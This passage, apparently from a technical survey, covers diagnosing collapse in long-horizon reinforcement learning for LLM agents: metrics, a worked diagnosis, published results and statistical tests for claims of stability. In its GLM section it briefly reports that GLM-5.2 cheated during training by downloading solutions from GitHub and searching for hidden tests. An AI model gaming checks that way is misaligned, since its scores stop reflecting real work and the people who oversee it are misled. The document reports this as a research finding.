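The last term is the variety within a single task, which the usual entropy measurements track. The *mutual information*, I, is the part that depends on the task.

Suppose a healthy agent has 16 equally likely lines of reasoning for each of 64 tasks, with no line shared between tasks. Its entropy within a task is 4 bits (log₂ 16), and the mutual information between task and reasoning is 6 bits (log₂ 64). A collapsed agent that uses the same 16 lines for every task has the same entropy within each task, but its mutual information is 0.

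To estimate this dependence during training, *RAGEN-2* takes each piece of reasoning in a batch and computes how probable it would be given every task input in the batch. The simplest score is the share of pieces that are most probable under their own task. With 64 tasks, guessing would get 1.6%. A finer score uses log-probabilities:

$$\hat I=\frac1N\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|z_i|}\left[\log p(z_i\mid x_i)-\log\frac1P\sum_{j=1}^{P}p(z_i\mid x_j)\right]$$

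Here N is the number of pieces of reasoning, P is the number of tasks and |z| is the length of a piece in tokens. The score approaches 0 when the reasoning fits every task equally well.

In runs of up to 400 updates with a 3-billion-parameter model, the reasoning's dependence on the input fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the score for this dependence had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. This makes the score useful but far from decisive. In one Sokoban run, 91% of the reasoning matched its own task when performance peaked, but success was only 16% at that peak and fell below 1% at some point in the run. Another run peaked at 45% success with only 36% of its reasoning matched, and it did not collapse.

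The proposed cause is that tasks where nearly all attempts get the same reward give a weak reward signal, while the entropy bonus and the penalty for leaving the starting model keep their usual strength and push in the same way on every task. Measurements supported this explanation, since the reward gradient grew with the variance of a task's rewards while the gradient from the other terms stayed flat.

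The remedy ranks tasks by reward variance and trains only on the top ones that together account for 90% of the total variance. In one Sokoban test, this kept 3.2 of 8 tasks on average. With PPO, the average peak success rate on four tasks rose from 67.6% to 74.5%, although with GRPO the peak rate on FrozenLake fell by 3 points. These are peak scores, so they are weak evidence of stability.

The interactive tasks had at most five turns, and the measure might need adjusting for a coding agent. A coding agent's reasoning usually names files from its own task, so it could stay easy to match to that task even after the rest of the reasoning had become a template.

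### Malformed turns and rare tokens

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kind of collapse that begins with the text a tool returns. The researchers used GRPO to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems with Python in up to five turns, a limit they later raised to ten. Single-turn training was smooth, but multi-turn training had repeated gradient spikes and collapsed.

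When tool output looks very different from the model's training text, the model's next response becomes more random. That response becomes part of the input for the following turn, so the randomness grows. In one attempt that Xue and colleagues traced, the first turn had high token probabilities, improbable passages appeared in the second and third, and the fourth was nonsense.

Improbable tokens also produce larger gradients. For a sampled token c, the gradient with respect to the model's raw output scores has a length proportional to

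$$\rho\,|\hat A|\,\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

The square root is about 0.1 when c has probability 0.9 and the rest is spread thinly over many tokens, but about 1.4, or 14 times as large, when c has probability 0.001 and another token has 0.95. The importance ratio ρ can multiply this further, since PPO's clip sets no upper limit on ρ when the advantage is negative.

The remedy looks for *void turns*, responses that contain neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, and leaves every attempt that contains one out of the update. The table gives the best scores within 1,000 gradient steps:

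| What training leaves out | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Tokens with the lowest probabilities | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Nothing, but a void turn ends the attempt | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Attempts with a void turn | 50.5% | 88.4% |

Removing tokens with high ratios barely helped, whereas SAO's two-sided mask kept similar training stable. Xue and colleagues say such thresholds are hard to tune, which may explain part of the difference.

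Filtering out every attempt that contains a void turn would discard a lot of data on long trajectories. If 1% of turns are void, independently of each other, the filter removes about 10% of ten-turn attempts but 87% of 200-turn attempts. It also removes the penalty for writing malformed turns. For a coding agent, the share of void turns is probably more useful as a warning than as a filter.

### A coding agent that stopped acting

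*LEGO-RL* documents a collapse in a 30-billion-parameter coding agent, over 29 logged steps:

| Measurement | Average of first five steps | Average of last five steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training reward | 0.351 | 0.050 |
| Turns per attempt | 18.9 | 0.96 |
| Tokens per turn | 650 | 2,397 |
| Entropy | 0.134 | 0.230 |
| Gradient norm | 0.31 | 0.034 |

The agent had stopped making valid tool calls. In a typical late attempt, it wrote its commands as code blocks inside prose, so the harness did not run them. Entropy rose, and the gradient ended up small because nearly every group of attempts had failed completely. An alarm set for falling entropy or a gradient spike at the end of the run would not have gone off.

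A turn count near 1 can result from a parsing error as well as from a failed policy. In another run in the same paper, all 1,024 attempts ended after one turn because the tool-call parser was incompatible with the model's format. Reading a few raw outputs is enough to distinguish the two causes.

### A guide to the measurements

No single measurement identifies the cause of a collapse. The table lists the main ones, with a check that helps to separate the possible causes:

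| Measurement | Bad reading | Causes it fits | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out success: share of tasks solved outside the training set | Falls, or stalls while training reward rises | Damaged policy, reward loophole, sandbox fault | Run an earlier checkpoint in the current sandbox; a lower score than before points to the sandbox |
| Reward spread: variation between attempts at one task | Near 0 | Mastery, tasks that are too hard, repetition | Look at the success rate, then compare the text of several attempts |
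| Entropy: how evenly probability is spread over next tokens | Long slide towards 0, or sudden rise | Growing confidence or repetition; exploration or incoherent text | Held-out success and share of malformed turns |
| Dependence on input: how well reasoning identifies its task | Near the level of guessing | Template collapse, or tasks that are too alike | Repeat with a few very different tasks |
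| Critic explained variance: share of reward variation predicted | Falling, or below 0 | Cold critic, fast-changing policy, almost no reward variation | Subtract the variance of the rewards from the squared error, then train the critic alone and see if it recovers |
| Gradient norm: size of the gradient | Spike, or near 0 | Extreme ratios or advantages; identical rewards | Find the tokens with the largest ratios and advantages |
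| Clipped tokens: share that PPO's clip removes | Sharp rise | Stale data, large updates, training-inference mismatch | Recompute probabilities with the weights that generated the data |
| Response length: tokens per attempt | Sudden fall, or many attempts at the limit | Lost tool use or early guessing; loops or harder work | Split it into turns per attempt and tokens per turn |
| Environment faults: share of attempts spoiled by software | Any lasting rise | Overloaded servers, or commands that overload them | Replay recorded commands in a fresh sandbox |

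In PPO training, the agent often makes only one attempt per task, so there is no spread in rewards across attempts at the same task to measure. To measure it, a team can have the agent attempt each task in a small fixed set several times every few updates.

### When a healthy reading misleads

A rising training reward is a good sign only if success on other tasks rises too. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a research agent in successive rounds. The training reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66, while the average score on agent benchmarks dropped from about 51 to 22.7. In a later round, the four attempts in each group became nearly identical, which left the agent nothing to learn from. The gradient norm fell from about 0.15 and settled near 0.003, which might have looked like stable training.

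A low clip rate is similarly weak evidence that a run is safe. PPO clipped almost nothing before VAPO's collapse, and the clip rate leaves out tokens with very large ratios and negative advantages, because PPO doesn't clip them. It is safer to also record the largest ratios, separately for positive and negative advantages.

Entropy alone is an unreliable sign of collapse, because it can fall in a healthy run and rise in a collapsing one. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that earned extra reward for accurate predictions. In one healthy run, entropy fell to 0.04 just before success jumped from 28% to 59%. A more reliable warning was the combination of falling entropy, near-perfect predictions and attempts that ran to the length limit. It appeared 15 to 30 steps before performance began to decline, though its thresholds came from only four collapsed runs. In *Diagnosing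 and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), collapse came with rising entropy.

Growing response length can be a good sign. In a successful *LEGO-RL* run, responses grew from 43,500 tokens to 90,900, mostly because the agent took more turns. It read more files before its first edit and more often reread files it had changed. But the share of validation attempts that used up their budget in repetitive loops also rose, from 1.6% to 5.4%. The share of groups with identical rewards rose from 44.7% to 51.4% by the end of the run, because the agent solved more of the tasks on every attempt.

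Explained variance becomes hard to interpret when nearly all attempts fail. Suppose a critic predicts the average reward correctly but adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its explained variance is −0.04 when half of the attempts succeed and about −1 when 1% do, although the random errors are the same size. The squared error can also mislead on its own, because it falls from 0.26 to about 0.02 as the rewards vary less. Subtracting the reward variance from the squared error leaves 0.01 in both cases, which shows that the critic's random errors haven't grown.

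Batch averages can also hide problems. Microsoft (2026) warned in January that drift in the text after tool calls can build up without showing in the overall entropy, reward or KL divergence. In a separate post in February, Microsoft (2026) described rewards that rose while the gradient came from a shrinking share of trajectories. Splitting the measurements by position relative to tool output, and recording how much each trajectory contributes to the gradient, would make both problems easier to find.

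### When to stop a run

Verma recommends setting alarm levels before training starts, and reports that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before they collapse. One suggested alarm is a steady fall in entropy from about 0.4 towards 0.05. These are a practitioner's rules of thumb, and the agent in *LEGO-RL* collapsed faster than that, with its entropy rising rather than falling.

*RAGEN-2* stops a run if the reward variance stays below 10% of its early level for five updates in a row, or if validation success stays below 1% for five evaluations. The variance rule can also stop a successful run. If the agent's success rate on a task rises from 50% to 98%, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.02, which is below the limit of 0.025.

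*Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents on trajectories of more than 75 turns and treated a sustained fall in entropy, combined with a plateau in reward, as the sign of collapse. When both appeared, it restored the policy and optimizer state from the last checkpoint before the collapse, then continued training with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus.

*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* defines collapse numerically. A run collapses at step t if the reward falls below half its value at t within the next 50 steps and stays there for at least 10 steps. Because this definition identifies a collapse only after the reward has fallen, it is better suited to counting collapses when comparing finished runs than to preventing them.

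### A worked diagnosis

The log below is for an imaginary PPO run on the coding agent, with asynchronous data and the usual one-sided clip. The gradient norm shown is the largest in the preceding 20 steps.

| Measurement | Step 100 | Step 120 | Step 140 | Step 160 | Step 180 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training reward | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Held-out success | 31% | 33% | 32% | 24% | 6% |
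| Reward spread within tasks | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Entropy | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Reasoning matched to its own task | 96% | 95% | 94% | 81% | 52% |
| Critic explained variance | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.19 | −0.45 |
| Gradient norm | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 14 |
| Clipped tokens | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Tokens per attempt | 38,000 | 40,000 | 41,000 | 36,000 | 17,000 |
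| Turns per attempt | 41 | 43 | 42 | 30 | 9 |
| Turns without a valid command | 1% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 58% |
| Environment faults | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

By step 180 almost every reading is bad, so the order in which they changed is more informative than the final column. At step 140, the reward and held-out success still look normal, but two other readings have clearly changed. The gradient norm is more than five times its earlier level, and malformed turns have risen from 1% to 4%.

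A sandbox fault is unlikely because the fault rate is flat, but that rate counts only the faults the software detects. The team therefore reruns the checkpoint from step 120 in the current sandbox. The checkpoint scores 33% again, which makes an undetected fault in the sandbox or the tests much less likely.

The Echo Trap doesn't fit either, since entropy rises and the reward spread holds steady until the reward falls. Template collapse would have lowered the measure of input dependence early, but it is still at 94% at step 140. The critic's explained variance gets worse only after the gradient spikes, so the critic's decline is more likely to be a result of the collapse than its cause.

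Only the importance ratios remain to be checked, and the team can learn little about them from the clip rate of 0.2%. The team lists the tokens with the largest ratios in the saved batches from steps 120 to 140. In successful attempts, no token that contributes to the update has a ratio above 1.2. In failed attempts, some ratios reach 340, nearly all on improbable tokens in or just after malformed turns.

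These ratios could come from stale data or from a training-inference mismatch. To find out which, the team recomputes the probabilities in the training software with the same weights that generated the tokens. The largest ratio is then 1.4, so the mismatch is small and most of the difference comes from later updates to the policy. Most likely, stale, improbable tokens in failed attempts produced very large gradients, which PPO's clip let through.

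The team can test this by restarting two runs from step 120, with the policy, critic and optimizer restored. One run keeps the old settings and the other adds a two-sided mask. If only the unmasked run collapses, that supports the diagnosis, although the team should repeat the pair with other seeds. If both collapse, as Xue and colleagues' experience with ratio filtering suggests they might, the team should next change how training handles the malformed turns.

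## What trained agents have achieved and how to judge a claim of stability

Researchers can use logs to work out why one run collapsed, but they need results from many runs to judge a training method. Few published results on long trajectories cover that many runs, and the best-known successes are the hardest to interpret.

### LOOP on AppWorld

Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, showed early on that PPO-style training works over tens of turns. They trained agents in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps. In one task, the agent must find out from text messages how much the user owes two friends, then pay them. The agent writes Python code that can call the apps' 457 functions. It is limited to 40 turns in training, and a task can take up to about 32,000 tokens. The reward is the share of the task's tests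 that pass, so it is less sparse than a coding agent's.

Their method, LOOP, keeps PPO's clipping and makes several updates per batch, but has no critic. It makes K attempts at each task and uses the average reward of the other attempts as the baseline for each one:

$$\hat A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(R_i-\bar R\right)$$

If the coding agent fixes the time-zone bug in one attempt out of four, the leave-one-out baseline gives the success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1/3, while subtracting the group average gives +0.75 and −0.25. For a group of G attempts, subtracting the group average scales the gradient by 1 − 1/G, and the leave-one-out baseline removes this factor.

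Training used only 72 tasks, three variants of each of 24 scenarios. A 32-billion-parameter model went from solving 39.2% of the 168 tasks in the standard test set to 71.3%, compared with 61.9% for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. The table compares versions of the method on the same test set:

| Version | Best run | Average of three runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LOOP, one ratio per token | 71.3% | 66.4% |
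| LOOP, one ratio per turn | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| LOOP, one ratio per attempt | 53.3% | 48.9% |
| LOOP per token, divided by the standard deviation | 61.9% | 59.6% |
| GRPO with one update per batch and no KL penalty | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| PPO with a critic | 50.8% | Not given |

The first column overstates what a team should expect from a single run. LOOP beat o1 by 9.4 points in its best run but by only 4.5 on average. (GRPO's best run scores below its average because Chen and colleagues picked the best run on separate validation tasks.)

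The first three rows are useful evidence about the unit of action because they differ only in the unit used for the importance ratio. All three give every token in an attempt the same advantage. Ratios for turns and whole attempts often hit the clipping limit, and training with them was unstable. Turn-PPO reports the opposite ranking, but it changed the advantages and the critic as well as the clipping.

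The last row is much weaker evidence against critics, because Chen and colleagues tested only a small one. It was a three-layer network that took the policy's internal state as input, and its training could not change the policy's weights. They trained it on 2,400 attempts before using it and limited its predictions to the range of possible rewards, but runs with λ at 0.95, 0.99 or 0.999 still diverged quickly, so they settled on λ = 1. They did not try a separate critic model or a λ that adapts to length, both of which later helped other teams.

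LOOP's agent kept its variety. In 100 attempts at one task late in training, it succeeded 98 times, and 94 of those successes used different sequences of function calls. It also learned to read the documentation more often and to give up less often after an error. Words such as "assuming" became about 30 times rarer on validation tasks, but on the training tasks they fell only from 1.94 to 1.54 per attempt, so the 30-fold figure should be quoted with care.

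Expert iteration, which trains the agent to imitate its own successful attempts, reached 58.3% in its best run. It stayed stable on stale data that often made the reinforcement learning methods diverge. A stable method can still learn less than a fragile one, so a claim of stability means little unless the gain in performance is also reported.

### SAO on real software bugs

The 30-billion-parameter coding model solved 23.0% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified before training, 27.0% after GRPO with SAO's mask, and 29.8% after SAO.

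The improvement over the starting model is fairly clear, but the lead of 14 problems over GRPO is not. Hou and colleagues give only the totals. As a hypothetical example, if SAO solved 40 problems that GRPO missed and GRPO solved 26 that SAO missed, the standard error of the difference would be about √66, or 8 problems. The lead would then be 1.7 standard errors, before allowing for variation between training runs, which they do not estimate.

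Their mathematics results help to show which part of SAO mattered. These are average scores over four competition benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Standard GRPO, last score before collapse | 67.7% |
| GRPO with the mask | 79.6% |
| SAO with the mask only | 80.9% |
| Full SAO | 83.6% |

The third row presumably uses one attempt per task and a critic, but without SAO's changes to critic training. If so, replacing groups with a critic added 1.3 points, and training the critic better added 2.7. The mask added 11.9 points. Readers who saw only a comparison between full SAO and standard GRPO might have credited the critic with a gain that came mostly from the mask. Hou and colleagues did not publish the same breakdown for the coding agent.

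### The GLM models

Z.ai switched from GRPO to training with a critic for GLM-5.2 because long attempts had to be split. The open-weight model has 744 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active per token. Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* (2026), reports that it scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 62.0 for GLM-5.1.

The critic may not account for all of those 19 points, because Z.ai also lengthened the context window, changed the architecture, concentrated training on long coding tasks and added a filter against cheating. Any of these changes could have raised the score. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that the model downloaded solutions from GitHub and searched for hidden tests during training, more often than its predecessor had. The filter blocks the offending command and returns a dummy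 reply so that the attempt can continue.

A critic does not seem necessary for long tasks. Z.ai trained GLM-5.1 before the switch, and the company says that model could already keep improving its work over "hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls".

GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can improve without a new algorithm. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2. DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that Z.ai applied its existing recipe, including SAO, to a larger and more varied set of environments. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* quotes the company's own summary: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." In another statement, quoted by Constellation Research, Z.ai describes the new tasks as closer to "real units of expert work". The model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives these scores:

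| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| SWE-Marathon | 19.4 | 42.5 |

If more and better environments can account for gains this large, a similar gain between two releases that use different algorithms is poor evidence about which algorithm is better.

### K2-Horizon

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence went the other way and trained its largest model with GRPO on complete multi-turn trajectories. Its report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), is unusually open, and the team released the training logs, data and code as well as the weights. The model has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active per token. The team trained five specialist versions with reinforcement learning, three of them on multi-turn agent tasks:

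| Specialist | Context limit | Average turns, start to end | Training reward, start to end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | 128,000 tokens | 20.0 to 14.1 | 69.3% to 80.3% |
| Tool use | 128,000 tokens | 13.4 to 19.3 | 47.3% to 53.0% |
| Search | 96,000 tokens | Not given | 55.4% to 61.8% |

The search result depends almost entirely on how one counts attempts that ran out of context. The averages above exclude them, and on their own would suggest a stable run that improved by six points. But the share of such attempts rose from 14.3% to 22.4% during training, and if they count as 0, the average reward rises only from 47.6% to 47.9%.

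The knowledge-work agent improved more convincingly. The share of tasks that it failed in all 32 attempts fell from 9.3% to 1.9%, so training did more than make it consistent on tasks it could already solve. However, about half of the 21.3-point rise in its training reward came from avoiding penalties for bad tool calls.

All of these runs were short: the tool-use run lasted 100 steps and the search run 40. The objective caps each token's importance ratio at 2 but keeps the token's gradient. CISPO does much the same, and it collapsed around step 130 on ALFWorld in the ARLArena experiments. *K2-Horizon* describes some safeguards against collapse, such as dropping any attempt that contains a token more than five policy versions old. Even so, 100 steps without a collapse is not much evidence that the objective would stay stable for 500.

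### Why a released model says little about its algorithm

The model that users download is often not the model that reinforcement learning produced. The K2 Team merged the weights of its five specialists and then trained the result on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 of the 13.3 days of post-training, and training on demonstrations took the rest. On the web-research benchmark BrowseComp, the starting model scored 59.2%, the search specialist 62.5%, and the merged model 68.1%, so merging raised the score more than the specialist's own training had. The KwaiKAT team also trained separate experts, then combined them by training a single student model to match their token probabilities (*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*).

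Rankings of released models can also support either algorithm, depending on which models are compared. On the tool-use benchmark Toolathlon Verified, K2-Horizon, which was trained with GRPO, scored 65.3. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which were trained with a critic, scored 59.9 and 73.0. The three models differ in size, data, base model and later training, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

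Selection makes this worse, because a company can restart a failing run from an earlier checkpoint, change the settings, or abandon the run and release a different model. The public then sees the success without knowing how many runs failed. A release can show that a team got the algorithm to work at that scale at least once, possibly with a lot of help. That is worth knowing, particularly for a model of GLM-5.2's size, but it doesn't show how often such runs succeed.

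### The runs side by side

The table lists the main long-trajectory results, including some from earlier sections. "Not given" means the figure does not appear in the published descriptions cited here. The gains are all in percentage points, but they cannot be compared between rows because the tasks differ.

| Agent and method | Parameters | Longest trajectory allowed | Policy updates | Training runs | Gain over starting model | Collapse |
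| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld, LOOP (no critic) | 32 billion | About 32,000 tokens, 40 turns | About 90 rounds of several updates | 3 | 27.2 on average | In the version with one ratio per attempt |
| Coding, SAO (critic) | 30 billion | 128,000 tokens, 300 turns | Not given for coding | Not given | 6.8 | None reported |
| Coding, GRPO with SAO's mask | 30 billion | 128,000 tokens, 300 turns | Not given for coding | Not given | 4.0 | None reported |
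| Coding, Li2SAO (groups, then critic) | 30 billion | 128,000 tokens, 300 turns | 200 | 1 per model | 5.6 and 5.0 | None reported |
| Coding, CompactionRL (critic) | 106 billion | 320,000 tokens in up to four segments | 100 | 2 | 6.6 | None reported |
| Terminal, PPO | 4 billion | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns | 200 | 1 per setting | 14.0 to 21.1 | None reported |
| Terminal, GRPO | 4 billion | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns | 200 | 1 per setting | 11.1 to 20.9 | None reported |
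| Tool use, K2-Horizon (GRPO) | 375 billion | 128,000 tokens | 100 | Not given | 5.7 in training reward | None reported |
| Search, K2-Horizon (GRPO) | 375 billion | 96,000 tokens | 40 | Not given | 6.4 or 0.3 in training reward | None reported |
| Coding, KAT-Coder-V2.5 (PPO) | Not given | Tasks of around 200 turns | Not given | One curve shown | Not given for PPO alone | Rare after sandbox repairs |
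| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 (critic) | About 750 billion | Not given for training | Not given | Not given | Not given for reinforcement learning alone | Not given |

No row has both trajectories of 200 turns and more than two known training runs, and none of the agents with a stated limit of 300 turns has a stated run length above 200 updates. The column for trajectory length gives limits, which makes the trajectories look longer than they were. The terminal agents averaged less than half their limit, and K2-Horizon's knowledge-work and tool-use agents averaged 13 to 20 turns.

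### Small benchmarks and long tasks

Some of the benchmarks are too small to separate the methods. If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error that comes from the choice of tasks is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5.3 percentage points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.2 points on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Running an agent several times on each task reduces the error from randomness in its attempts, but not the error from the limited number of tasks. Testing two agents on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because some of the error cancels.

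A more basic problem is that short tasks do not test what goes wrong in long ones. Suppose an agent solves 71% of its 15-turn tasks. If errors were independent and it could never repair them, its success rate at 200 turns would be

$$0.71^{200/15}\approx 0.010$$

Real agents can repair mistakes, so the 1% figure is too low. But testing a method only at 15 turns does not expose it to rewards this sparse, predictions this distant or data this stale.

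GLM-5.2's evaluation results show a similar gap. It came within four points of Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but The Decoder reports that it reached half of Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Marathon, which includes tasks such as building a compiler. From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, the score rose by about 9% in relative terms on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and more than doubled on SWE-Marathon. Neither comparison measures training stability, but both show that a score on shorter tasks can be a poor predictor of a score on much longer ones.

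### Six tests for a stability claim

**Repeated runs.** If n independent runs all survive, the highest collapse rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If no run collapses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collapse rate is 95% for one run, 63% for three and 45% for five. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 5% of runs collapse takes 59 runs without a failure. Showing that one method is more stable than another can take fewer. If all three baseline runs collapse and all three runs of a new method survive, two equally stable methods would still produce that result by chance one time in 20. With ten runs each, seven baseline collapses and none for the new method would occur by chance less than one time in 600.

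A team should choose the number of updates before training and report the score after the last one, because the best checkpoint may come from before a collapse. The run also has to be long enough for late failures like Search-R1's to appear.

Two methods given the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computation, because a critic and a group of attempts use memory and processor time differently. Reporting the number of attempts, processor hours and elapsed time would let readers judge the trade-off.

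**In a fair comparison, the baseline gets the same repairs as the new method.** In SAO's mathematics results, most of its lead over standard GRPO disappeared when GRPO also received the mask. The baseline also needs the same sandbox repairs, task filters and tuning time, because a carefully tuned new method will often look more stable than a baseline with settings copied from another task.

To claim that a method stays stable at 200 turns because of some feature, a team should vary the trajectory length while keeping the model, type of task and number of updates fixed. The team could do this by building tasks from one, three or six linked bugs in the same code. Just raising the turn limit is not enough, because the agent may not use the extra turns. Success would become rarer as the number of bugs increased, so the team would also need to start some attempts with part of the work done, to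 separate the effect of length from that of a sparser reward.

A claim of stable training should come with a report of the failed runs, because the number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes. *K2-Horizon* describes one failed run, in which the entropy of its smallest model (0.9 billion parameters) collapsed under the mathematics recipe. The team then alternated mathematics and coding, a change that would be hard to understand if the paper had left out the failure.

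### Applying the tests to LOOP and SAO

| Test | LOOP in AppWorld | SAO on coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated runs | Three per group-based method, none reported for the critic | No number given |
| Planned length and final score | No, the best checkpoint on validation tasks | No planned length given |
| Matched computation | Shared settings, but different numbers of updates per batch | Same attempts per update, with extra computation for the critic |
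| Same repairs for the baseline | Mostly for GRPO, but not for PPO with a critic | Yes for the mask |
| Horizon varied alone | No | No |
| Failed runs reported | Yes, including diverging values of λ | Collapsed baselines on mathematics, nothing on failed SAO runs |

The evidence about reliability is better for LOOP, even though it is the older method and its attempts were much shorter. Its three runs are enough to reveal a large difference, such as the instability of using one ratio per attempt, but barely enough to support its main result. LOOP's average lead over GRPO without a KL penalty is 6.2 points, which is just under two standard errors if the reported standard deviations of 4.8 and 2.8 points reflect variation between runs.

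Hou and colleagues compared SAO and GRPO more fairly on coding, because both methods used the mask that stopped GRPO from collapsing on mathematics. But the result cannot support a claim that SAO is more stable, because neither method is reported to have collapsed and their scores differ only modestly.

Settling the question for coding agents would take a lot of compute. If a team trained SAO and masked GRPO on tasks of about 30 turns and about 200 turns, with five runs in each of the four conditions, 500 updates per run and 128 attempts per update, it would need 1.28 million coding attempts, half of them around 200 turns long. Even if none of the five runs in a condition collapsed, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 45%. The team could use less compute by running many repeats with a small model to find the conditions in which it fails, then training the large model in those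 conditions.
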